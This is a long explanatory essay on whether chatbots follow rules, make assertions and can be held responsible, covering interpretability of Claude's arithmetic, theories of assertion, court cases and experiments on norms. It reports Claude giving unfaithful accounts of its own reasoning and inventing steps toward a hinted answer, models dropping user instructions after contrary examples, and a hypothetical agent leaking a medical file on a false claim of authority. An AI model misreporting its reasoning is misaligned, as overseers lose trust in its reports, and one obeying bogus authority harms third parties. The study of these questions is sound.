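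The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. It has memorised that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, much as people memorise sums of single digits, but it puts the whole answer together from parts.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active when a period had begun at minute 6, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted an end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature plays the role shown in the graph, because the change appeared in Claude's own output.

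*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including a neuron that tracks the last digit of the sum. That study traced individual neurons instead of building an imitation network, so the pattern is less likely to be a by-product of Anthropic's method.

But the method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The imitation leaves some of the computation unexplained. It also takes the model's attention patterns, which move information from one part of the text to another, as given. It remains unclear how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and newer models may add differently.

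### What the mechanism leaves open

Test scores alone could not have ruled out a memorised table, because a complete table gets every sum right. Attribution graphs can rule out such alternatives outside arithmetic too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude considers a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and suggests asking her about visual disturbances. In the graph, the symptoms activate a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, alongside features for a rival diagnosis. The preeclampsia feature then activates features for further symptoms to ask about, which suggests that Claude did more than make a superficial association between words. The paper compares this process to a doctor's differential diagnosis. A model can also take more than one route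 to an answer. When Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found that it worked out the answer by way of Texas and also used a shortcut.

Examining a model's internal computation partly answers the sceptic. A circuit that computed quus would need a mechanism that switched its output to 5 when either number reached 57. No such mechanism appears in the graph for 36 + 59, although 59 is above the limit. But the sceptic can propose a rule that differs from addition only for longer numbers, and a graph for a two-digit sum doesn't show what the model does with twenty-digit numbers.

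The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* describes an experiment in which o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but was right only 69.2% of the time when multiplying six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. One could say that it follows the rule for multiplication but makes mistakes with long numbers, or that it follows another rule that agrees with multiplication for short ones. The post points out that a nine-year-old can pass a multiplication exam without being tested on such long numbers, and that adults also make mistakes with them.

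A complete account of the mechanism wouldn't show which of these descriptions is correct. Suppose, to simplify, that Claude always picks the number with the right last digit that is closest to its rough estimate. If its estimate for 36 + 59 had been 88 instead of 92, it would have answered 85. A child who adds the columns and forgets to carry also gets 85. An attribution graph could show that the model reached 85 in a different way from the child, which would help anyone trying to fix it. But the graph would trace the steps to 85 in the same way as the steps to 95, and nothing in it would mark 85 as a mistake. People can call 85 a mistake only if they know that the model was supposed to add. They know this because the user asked for a sum, or because the developers trained the model to give correct ones.

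A scan of the child's brain wouldn't show that her answer was a mistake either, so models and people don't differ in this respect. Pettit's account is a more promising place to look for a difference. Suppose a user insists that 36 + 59 is 85. A system that is trying to get the sum right should check, perhaps by subtracting 59 from 85 and getting 26, and then explain that the user forgot to carry. If the system gives in, it is behaving like the hunters who shrug and part. Even a chatbot that checked every time might not satisfy Pettit's definition, because he requires the effort to be conscious, and no attribution graph shows that.

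### The method a model reports

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the calculation in this longer conversation and found the same features and parallel paths as before, so Claude had used a different method from the school one it described.

They attribute this to Claude having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but having learned to add through adjustments to its weights that improved its answers. This supports Broersen's claim that what a chatbot knows about an activity may have no connection with how it does it. In this case, though, both the explanation and the answer are correct arithmetic.

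Claude can follow the rule of addition without carrying the 1, so its false report doesn't show that it fails to follow the rule. The rule requires the answer 95 but permits any method of reaching it, such as using an abacus. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and carrying the 1 does justify 95. For a sum, a sound justification is usually enough. Whether the explanation also describes the actual process matters more when a chatbot says that it kept a secret because the user spoke in confidence, since it may only have been responding to the words "keep this secret".

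Claude's reports of its reasoning are sometimes accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude wrote out its reasoning for the square root of 0.64, the features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active inside it. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led there. The blog post on arithmetic raises a related doubt. Teachers accept pupils' written reasoning as a sign of how they work, but a language model's written reasoning is simply more output. Claude's remark about carrying can't have influenced its answer of 95, because the remark came afterwards.

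People misdescribe their own methods too. An adult may work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, then tell a child that she carried the 1. Anthropic notes that even neuroscientists don't know in detail how their own brains work. But the adult probably learned to carry and used the method for years, so her explanation describes something she has done on other occasions, whereas Claude's explanation came from other people's descriptions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) found that models have some ability to monitor their own states, but that this ability is coarse, depends on context and seems to differ in kind from the human one. It also varied among models of similar capability, so post-training may affect it.

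Lawson's diagnosis of Kripke's problem helps explain why these reports seem to matter so much. She argues that two of his requirements appeal to us from different points of view. It seems obvious to a speaker that the meaning of "plus" guides her to the answer, but it seems just as obvious to an observer that people can be wrong about what they are doing. We have only the observer's view of a chatbot, and its description of its own view may be borrowed from human writing. But researchers can intervene in a model in ways they could hardly attempt with a person. If a chatbot says that it kept a secret because someone confided in it, they can look for features that represent being told something in confidence, suppress them and see whether it still keeps the secret.

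## Whether a chatbot can be held to what it says

Suppose an experiment showed that a chatbot had kept a secret because a user confided in it. The user still wouldn't know whether she may reproach the chatbot if the secret gets out, because that depends on whether the chatbot owes her anything.

Philosophers who study what speakers owe their hearers have looked most closely at assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. Chatbots also seem to assert things far more often than they promise. A user who asks a chatbot when the last train leaves gets a sentence that looks just like Ana's claim to Ben, and may miss the train if it is wrong.

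### The norms of assertion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rival views of when a speaker may assert something. The truth norm requires that what she says be true, and the justification norm requires that she have good enough reasons for it. The belief norm requires only that she believe it. The knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defends, requires that she know it.

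Williamson supports the knowledge norm with the example of a large, fair lottery. The draw has taken place, but nobody has seen the result. Telling a friend "Your ticket did not win" seems wrong, even though the statement is almost certainly true. The knowledge norm explains this, because the speaker doesn't know that the ticket lost. Another argument for the norm is that "How do you know that?" is a fair reply to an assertion. Critics answer that a speaker can answer that question just by giving good reasons. "Are you sure?" is an equally fair reply, and few people conclude from this that speakers must be certain.

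The norms give different verdicts on these cases:

| Case | Truth | Justification | Belief | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man reads 4.35 from a stopped clock, and it happens to be 4.35 | allowed | allowed | allowed | not allowed |
| A woman says she has a cat at home, not knowing that thieves have taken it | not allowed | allowed | allowed | not allowed |
| A creationist teacher tells her class what the evidence shows about human evolution | allowed | allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
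| A man states a hunch as fact, and it turns out to be true | allowed | not allowed | allowed | not allowed |

The justification column uses the versions of that norm that don't require a speaker to believe what she says. Many philosophers think the first three speakers do nothing wrong, which favours this kind of norm.

Experiments on ordinary people's judgements about assertion have produced conflicting results. In a 2013 study by John Turri, Maria wrongly thinks she owns a 1990 Rolex because the inventory of her watch collection lists one. Most participants said she should not tell a guest that she has one, which favours norms that require truth. When later researchers asked whether such assertions were permissible, most participants said they were. Marsili and Wiegmann argue that Turri's participants took "should" to mean what would serve Maria's purposes. The newer results favour norms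 that require justification, but according to the encyclopedia the matter isn't settled.

If justification is enough, a speaker can properly assert something she doesn't believe, as the teacher does. This removes one reason to think chatbots could never satisfy the norm of assertion. But satisfying the norm doesn't turn an output into an assertion. An accurate clock satisfies the truth norm without asserting anything, while a liar still makes an assertion despite breaking a norm. On accounts that define assertion by its norm, whether an output is an assertion depends on whether the speaker is subject to that norm.

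The American philosopher C. S. Peirce held that someone who asserts something becomes liable to social or moral penalties if it is false, unless she has a good excuse. This resembles signing a contract, because the hearer gains a right to complain. The speaker risks less blame if she says "The last train has probably gone" than if she leaves out "probably", and more if she swears that it has gone. On Brandom's account, she also takes on a duty to defend the claim or withdraw it. On these views, whether a chatbot can assert anything depends partly on whether anyone can hold it liable in this way.

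### The thermometer with a feedback button

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, say a machine can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think a model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness or "groundedness" (roughly, support from sources) may give a model's outputs this descriptive function.

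Williams and Bayne (2024) report in *Chatting with Bots* that Butlin and Viebahn think sanctions require three things. In the timetable example, Ben must track how credible Ana is, Ana must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for her. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can track a chatbot's credibility. They also allow that some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since human assessments shape their behaviour in post-training. But they deny that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot.

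Butlin and Viebahn defend the last condition with the example of a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people press a button a certain number of times to report wrong readings. People are tracking its accuracy, and it responds to their complaints, yet it seems implausible that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button sanctions it. They conclude that the thermometer lacks interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about some properties of itself or its environment. Löhr quotes them as saying that LaMDA and Sparrow, chatbots from Google and DeepMind, have no interests of their own.

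Chatbots may have more trouble with sensitivity than Butlin and Viebahn allow. The people who shape a model in post-training are mostly raters, but the user is the one who needs to hold it to a claim. If Ben stops believing what a chatbot says about trains, its weights don't change. Its developer may notice the complaints and retrain it, but then the developer, rather than the chatbot, has responded to the loss of trust. Ana, by contrast, can change her own habits because Ben no longer believes her.

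The thermometer example shows that tracking and sensitivity aren't enough, but it doesn't show that interests are the missing element. Williams and Bayne point out that a thermometer also can't defend or explain a reading, or switch from stating facts to telling a story. If an engineer gave it these abilities, they say, it would be less obvious that the thermometer wasn't asserting anything.

Whether a speaker must have interests to be held to what it says depends on what sanctions are for. If they exist to make speakers careful, recalibration may work as well as embarrassment. If they exist to punish speakers for misleading someone, the speaker must be able to lose something. Peirce's word "penalties" suggests that sanctions are meant to punish, and an articulate thermometer couldn't be punished because it has nothing to lose.

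The philosopher John Haugeland put a similar worry more bluntly: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." But speakers can care about different things. A con man who cares a great deal about his credibility and very little about the truth can still make assertions, and so can a scholar who cares about the truth but doesn't mind what anyone thinks of her. Butlin and Viebahn therefore can't require speakers to care about the truth. They require only that a loss of credibility leave the speaker worse off.

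LaMDA and Sparrow date from 2022 or earlier, and current agents are harder to assess. If people stop trusting an agent's progress reports, they may cut off its access to the files it needs, and it will fail at its task. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that this is bad only for whoever wanted the work done. That seems right if the agent only carries out other people's aims, but it is less clear if the agent has aims of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on that point inconclusive.

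The theories of assertion may be too demanding. In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever predict that existing theories will prove too centred on humans, and that philosophers will find a more abstract notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to develop the new theory and then show that it was better than the existing ones. Cappelen and Dever leave both tasks to others, and Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category at all.

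### What users owe a chatbot

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots cannot make assertions because of how people may treat them. He starts from Paul Grice's view that conversation is cooperative, with speakers trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. According to Almotahari, a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for her partner. She gives proper weight to what he wants from the conversation when she decides what to say, and acts accordingly.

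Almotahari then argues that in a joint activity, anyone who receives this respect ought to return it. Someone who doesn't return it takes advantage of their partner's efforts without doing their share. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for a user, she would owe it some in return. But she doesn't seem to. She owes a friend an explanation or an apology if she walks away while the friend is in the middle of a sentence, but she owes a chatbot nothing if she closes the browser tab while it is still producing its reply. Almotahari concludes that chatbots have no discursive respect and can't be cooperative speakers. He also concludes that they can't assert, since people who assert things typically pass on knowledge by cooperating.

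Some users feel that they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who feel uncomfortable when a video game rewards cruelty to animals, though they know the animals aren't real. He accepts that people might learn a great deal from an accurate chatbot, but he thinks they would learn from it much as they learn from an animal's alarm call, without anyone having assured them that the information is true.

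The example of the closed tab may not support Almotahari's argument. Suppose a clerk at an information desk tells travellers to leave as soon as they have heard enough. A traveller who hurries off while the clerk is mid-sentence doesn't wrong her, even though she has been taking full account of what he wanted to know. A chatbot's goal in a conversation, if it has one, is probably to help the user, and a user who leaves with her answer hasn't frustrated that goal. So the user may owe the chatbot nothing because it has nothing at stake, even if it does take her goals into account.

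Almotahari has a possible answer. He suggests that respect is due to those who can suffer when others withhold it. Disrespect can make a person feel small, and he thinks current chatbots can't suffer in this way. But this raises Butlin and Viebahn's question about interests again. The argument also has a gap, because a speaker might be disposed to get things right for someone without being vulnerable to disrespect.

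Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a technical sense. He says that conversations with very young children aren't cooperative in Grice's sense, because adults make most of the effort and don't expect equal treatment. So a toddler who tells her father that the cat is on the table hasn't asserted it in Almotahari's sense, though her father could still correct her if the cat was on the chair.

### Proxies, props and toddlers

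People treat what chatbots produce as claims. They check them, quote them and complain when they are false. In 2013, Philip Nickel tried to account for speech by machines by treating the machines as proxies. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She says the words in the shop, but the request is her father's, and he is responsible for it. On this account, a person or company is responsible for what a machine says, though in some cases nobody is.

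A father who sends his daughter to ask for something knows what the request is, but when a general-purpose chatbot answers a question about medieval taxes, nobody at the company has seen or endorsed the answer. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a clearer case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind whatever it produces. Williams and Bayne note that an account based on such cases covers only chatbots that speak for a person or organisation.

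Butlin and Viebahn raise another problem for the proxy account. Someone who reads out another person's script isn't asserting anything himself, but a spokesman who chooses his own words asserts what his employer believes, and others can blame him if he gets it wrong. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it is more like the spokesman. But a spokesman has to be able to make assertions, and the proxy account was meant to avoid claiming that chatbots can.

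These objections are strong if the proxy account is meant to identify who is speaking. They are weaker against the claim that companies should answer for what their chatbots produce. An employer can be liable for a delivery driver's carelessness without having driven the van.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) proposes that people who talk to chatbots engage in make-believe, and that the outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within the fiction. The make-believe is "prop-oriented", meaning that people use it to learn about the object they are pretending with. For example, someone who says a town lies on the heel of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but the listener learns where the town is. A chatbot can give people knowledge in a similar way, and Mallory connects this to how scientists learn from instruments.

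Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account makes the difference between a chatbot and a calculator too small. Mallory denies that the two differ deeply in their capacity for speech, and treats the chatbot as simply a better prop. Yet a chatbot can explain what it has produced and change it when someone objects. His claim that a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning also conflicts with Koch's argument that names in them can refer.

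A further difficulty is that people act on what chatbots tell them and can lose money when it is false, and that loss isn't part of any fiction. Mallory could reply that someone who gets lost because of a badly drawn map also has a real complaint, against the map's publisher. On this reply, as on the proxy account, the complaint is against people rather than the chatbot.

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". They compare chatbots with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She doesn't fully understand what assertion involves and has little idea of a reputation for truthfulness, but she is doing part of what adults do when they assert things. Williams and Bayne think the capacity to assert develops bit by bit, like the ability to walk, with no sharp line between those who have it and those who don't.

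Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots have several of the relevant features to some degree. Chatbots defend and retract claims, and they switch between statements, questions and fiction. People who complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" are already distinguishing falsehoods it presents as fact from falsehoods in a story. Williams and Bayne also cite research by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two of Meta's Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. By shifting this activity, Marks and Tegmark made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests that the models have states somewhat like beliefs. The evidence that chatbots can reason about what other people think was weaker, because the abilities that researchers found were brittle.

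The proposal describes chatbots' abilities better than a flat yes or no, but it is less helpful on what users may demand. Green and Michel object that promising, asserting and betting don't come in degrees. A user who misses her train because a chatbot gave her the wrong time wants to know whether anyone owes her an apology, and telling her that the chatbot half asserted the time doesn't answer that. But binding can be partial in other ways. The law often lets children out of contracts that would bind an adult, and parents correct a toddler's mistakes without blaming her. A proto-asserter might likewise be open to correction but not to blame. However, an adult will usually take responsibility for a toddler, and correcting her helps her become a full speaker.

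### Löhr's responsibility gap

Löhr thinks that sending every complaint to the company leaves something out, because a speech act creates obligations to particular people. If Ana tells Ben that the bank opens on Sunday, she owes it to him, not to the public, to have a good reason for saying so. A "speech act responsibility gap" appears when a user looks for someone who personally owes her an answer and there is no one suitable.

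Löhr's example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary household assistant that keeps learning after it is sold. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her a remedy. But suppose it promises to turn the oven on at six, and she comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with the device, because the manual warned that it would make mistakes while it learned. Löhr thinks she can't reasonably blame Amazon for this broken promise, and Amazon couldn't explain it anyway.

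Löhr would rather broaden the notion of responsibility than deny that chatbots speak. He argues that if Alexa isn't speaking, we have no words for what it does.

Denying that Alexa speaks isn't as bad as he suggests. In a footnote, he says he is claiming only that speech acts normally have normative consequences, not that they make no sense without norms. So Alexa's owner can still say that it produced a meaningful but false sentence and that she relied on it, without deciding whether Alexa undertook an obligation. The manual alone also doesn't settle what Amazon owes her, since a company can't escape responsibility for every mistake just by calling its product a learner.

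Holding chatbots responsible for what they say seems more reasonable if we divide responsibility into parts. A speaker who has said something false may owe her hearer a correction, an explanation, an apology and compensation. A chatbot can already correct itself and sometimes give a useful explanation. But it has no money to pay compensation, and an apology may mean little from something that loses nothing by being wrong. One could therefore expect a chatbot to correct itself and a company to provide the rest.

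### Who has had to answer in court

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a passenger who relied on false information from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date, even if he had already travelled. Its reply linked to a page which said that the airline didn't give bereavement refunds after travel. Air Canada refused his claim, and he took it to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims.

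Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

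The tribunal treated the chatbot's reply like any other text on Air Canada's website, so it didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show that the chatbot ran on a language model. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts.

Even so, the case is awkward for Löhr, who associates companies with impersonal responsibility. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer, which is a duty to a particular person. Löhr could answer that a proxy account works well in cases like this, where an airline's chatbot describes the airline's own fares.

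The proxy account fits *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) less well. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. The journalist soon found out that this was untrue and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost, partly because the court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and what he already knew. The court also found that OpenAI hadn't been negligent.

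A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes works a little like Ana's "probably", because it reduces how far a hearer may rely on what follows. But Ana says "probably" about a particular train, while a general warning covers true and false sentences alike, so users can't tell from it which ones to check. If the warning always protected the company, the company could present every answer confidently without being responsible for any of them.

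In another case, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, killed himself. In an early ruling in 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, and she let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the product was defective. Courts can therefore consider a company's responsibility even if its chatbot's output isn't speech.

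### Legal duties without legal persons

In all these cases the claim was against a company. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose placing some legal duties on AI systems themselves. They worry that agents able to do expert work on a computer could also commit computer crimes for whoever instructs them. They argue that, in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design agents to be loyal to the people they serve but to refuse illegal orders.

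Under the proposal by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, agents could have legal duties without being legal persons, who can typically own property, make contracts and sue. The law could state what an agent must not do without giving it any rights or deciding whether it is conscious. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that current models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, so it is no longer necessary to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier scholars often imagined.

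Butlin and Viebahn's third condition raises the objection that a fine or a prison sentence would mean nothing to an agent with no interests. One can reply that the duty matters mainly before a breach, because it gives developers a standard to design for and testers a standard to judge the agent by. If the agent breaks the law anyway, people can stop and correct it, and courts can penalise whoever built or deployed it carelessly. The agent would be answerable in a limited sense, in that others could rightly correct it for breaking a rule that applied to it, but any penalty would fall on someone else.

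Sceptics may say that the rule applies only to the people, just as a law against dogs biting postmen puts a legal duty on the owners and not on the dogs. But a dog can't read the law, so its owner has to train or muzzle it. An agent that can read a privacy statute may be able to work out that complying with a request nobody foresaw would break it, and refuse. This makes it more useful to address the rule to the agent, though it doesn't show that the agent accepts the rule's authority.

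In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitive systems from norm-responsible agents. A norm-sensitive system tracks norms and adjusts when it departs from them. A norm-responsible agent also recognises that the norms bind it, and treats its claims as commitments for which others may hold it to account. Leighton thinks chatbots are clearly norm-sensitive but entirely lack norm-responsibility. Part of his evidence is that a chatbot's corrections may not outlast the conversation. He considers this a difference in kind, because norm-responsibility requires awareness of oneself as a participant.

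Leighton's distinction concerns what a system can recognise. A rule can apply to someone who doesn't recognise it, just as a promise can bind someone who has forgotten it. Hart thought that a legal system could exist even if ordinary citizens obeyed only out of fear of punishment, as long as its officials treated its basic rules as standards for their own conduct. So a chatbot's failure to recognise a law's authority wouldn't by itself exempt it from that law. Passing a law that imposed duties on chatbots also wouldn't make them able to recognise its authority.

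This ability matters in practice when someone claims authority they don't have. Suppose a manager tells an agent that the company has suspended the privacy law for the week, and asks for a colleague's medical file. A system that obeys anything described as law in its instructions may hand over the file. To refuse for the right reason, it has to work out that a company can't suspend a statute. Researchers can test for this ability, though it wouldn't satisfy Leighton, who also requires self-awareness.

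## What experiments show about learning and applying norms

Experiments on chatbots and norms test several different abilities. In some, a model predicts how people judge everyday behaviour. In others, it has to follow an instruction when something in the text pulls it the other way, or identify the morally important details in a story that doesn't point them out. In a few, it has to work out an unfamiliar rule from how others react. Models have done best at predicting familiar judgements, but doing well at this is little evidence that they can do the other tasks.

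### Predicting what people approve of

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with individual people at judging how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. The researchers paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, and 555 people in the United States rated them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated 50 scenarios, and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, estimate the average rating for every scenario. They compared its typical error with how far each participant's own ratings lay from the averages.

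GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants. In a second study with later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%. These results count against the idea that a system must live among people to know their everyday norms. They also suggest that text teaches models more than just how often people do things. People rarely do jigsaw puzzles in a park, for example, but few would disapprove of it.

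The comparison favours the models, however, because they estimated the average while the participants gave their own judgements. Suppose four people rate singing on a bus 1, 2, 4 and 5. The average is 3, so a model that answers 3 makes no error. The four people miss by 2, 1, 1 and 2, although none of them has misunderstood anything. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates appropriateness is estimating a shared standard, not stating a preference. That is partly true, but the participants might have come closer to the average if they had been trying to guess it. The models also used a finer scale, but this matters less, because GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants when the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers.

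Some of GPT-4.5's errors were large. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, compared with people's rating of 7.72, and reading in church 2.73, compared with 6.43. Perhaps people pictured a hymn book, while the model's estimate reflected texts about bored churchgoers reading novels. The models in the two studies tended to make the same errors, so a second model would often fail to catch the first one's mistakes.

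Predicting approval is also different from approving. A visitor who finds a taboo absurd can still predict who will disapprove when someone breaks it. Hart would say that she takes the external point of view. Strimling and colleagues accept this limit, saying that their test measures how well a model extracts a collective signal from its training data, not human-like social understanding.

A later study by some of the same researchers found much weaker results across cultures (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*). It used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated every society's average rating for every scenario. The researchers checked separately whether the models got the size of the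 differences right and whether they ranked the societies correctly from less to more accepting. If three societies' real averages for kissing in a park are −2, 0 and 2, a model that answers −1, 0 and 1 has the order right but halves the differences. A model that answers 2, 0 and −2 has the right spread but the wrong order.

The models did poorly on both. On average, the differences they estimated were 43% to 49% as large as the measured ones, depending on the model. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more openly about cultural differences in what is vulgar. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same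 Arabic questionnaire, yet no model reproduced the difference between their answers, whether asked in English or Arabic.

These results don't put the models below an ordinary person, since few people could say how ninety societies regard newspaper reading. But most people know the norms of their own society, and a chatbot has users in all of these societies. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. A user who doesn't mention where she lives may therefore get advice suited to somewhere else. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack knowledge of the norms or have it but fail to express it in numbers.

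Knowing a norm also involves knowing what to expect when someone breaks it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) call these shared expectations "metanorms". They collected 450 stories of violations and people's judgements of how the violator and the observers would feel and what the observers would do. Six models predicted punishment too often in cases where people expected nobody to act. Their predictions also got worse the less well the observer knew the violator.

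Leibo and colleagues define a norm as a pattern of sanctioning, so by this definition a model that expects the wrong sanctions has the norm partly wrong. The error may come from the training text, because people write about the time a stranger shouted at someone for dropping litter but seldom about the many times everyone walked past. A chatbot asked how neighbours will react to a noisy party may therefore predict a harsher reaction than they would actually have.

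### Using a norm nobody has mentioned

Norms also help people understand each other. "Can you pass me a mug?" usually means a clean one if the speaker wants coffee, and a dirty one if she is washing up. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) generated 9,000 scenes in which such a norm gives an ambiguous request a likely meaning. Each scene had five to eight objects. They tested twelve models, most of them small.

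GPT-4.1 did best when given only the description, choosing the expected object in 57% of the scenes. When the researchers added a formal description of the scene and a list of the norms, it chose correctly in 99.6% of them. The formal description made little difference by itself, so the list of norms must explain most of the improvement. The average across all twelve models rose from 44% to 71%.

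Abrams and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have little knowledge of implicit norms but can follow them once they are written down. Another explanation is that GPT-4.1 may have known the norms without applying them to a request that didn't mention them, until the list made clear which ones mattered. If asked, it could very probably have said that people should serve drinks in clean mugs. Both explanations fit the results, but only the first would mean that the model needs to be taught new norms.

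A score of 57% may also be less bad than it looks. The researchers started with 120 handwritten scenes and kept the 51 in which the expected object won or tied for the most votes from human participants. Participants could choose several objects, and often did. Even in the 51 scenes, they chose only the expected object in just 31% to 65% of their answers, depending on the norm. A helper in a real kitchen could ask which mug the speaker meant, but the test didn't allow this.

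### When a pattern contradicts an instruction

Abrams and colleagues' models did well once they were given the rule. But a model can stop following a rule it has been given because the rest of the text shows something different. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) set up conversations in which a user told the model to answer every question with a fixed answer, such as "USA". They then added between 1 and 50 exchanges in which the model appeared to have answered "EU" instead, and finished with a new question. The model could either follow the user's instruction or continue the pattern.

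With fixed phrases like these, the 13 models followed the instruction between 1% and 99% of the time, averaged over all lengths of conversation. Four followed it half the time or less after a single contrary answer, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still followed it 95% of the time after 50 such answers. Scores on a hard science test, used as a measure of general ability, showed no significant relation to how well a model kept following the instruction.

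Models held out longer when their answers varied, as when the user wanted each question translated into Russian and the earlier replies were in French. The average rate rose from 27% with fixed phrases to 43% with such tasks. The variety of the output seems to matter more than whether the task makes the model attend to each question. Camassa and Shiller tested this with three models. Labelling each question "science" or "humanities" requires attention to it, but the models gave way about as easily as with a fixed phrase. They held out longer when they wrote varied sentences unrelated to the question.

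Following the pattern isn't always a mistake. If a customer asks a shop assistant to speak French, and they then chat in English for an hour without complaint, the assistant may reasonably assume the request no longer applies. That could excuse a model that starts following the pattern after 50 exchanges, but hardly one that does so after the first. Margaret Gilbert's friends still had a norm of sending thank-you notes when few of them sent any. A system that treats one lapse as the end of a rule couldn't follow a norm like theirs.

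Whether some models followed an instruction depended heavily on its content. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions that fitted its training or the facts, such as to say "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but only 6% of instructions to say the opposite. This could be a response to a norm of honesty, but a learned reluctance to write certain sentences would produce the same result. Also, when the user asked for "The earth is flat", the earlier answers had all said that it was round, so both the pattern of answers and the training favoured "round".

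Camassa and Shiller had two models write out their reasoning before answering, and both followed the instruction more often. With fixed phrases, Hermes-4 70B, an open model from Nous Research, rose from 2% to 68%, and GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to about 65%. In some cases, however, Hermes-4 correctly concluded in its written reasoning that it should follow the instruction, then gave the answer that fitted the pattern instead.

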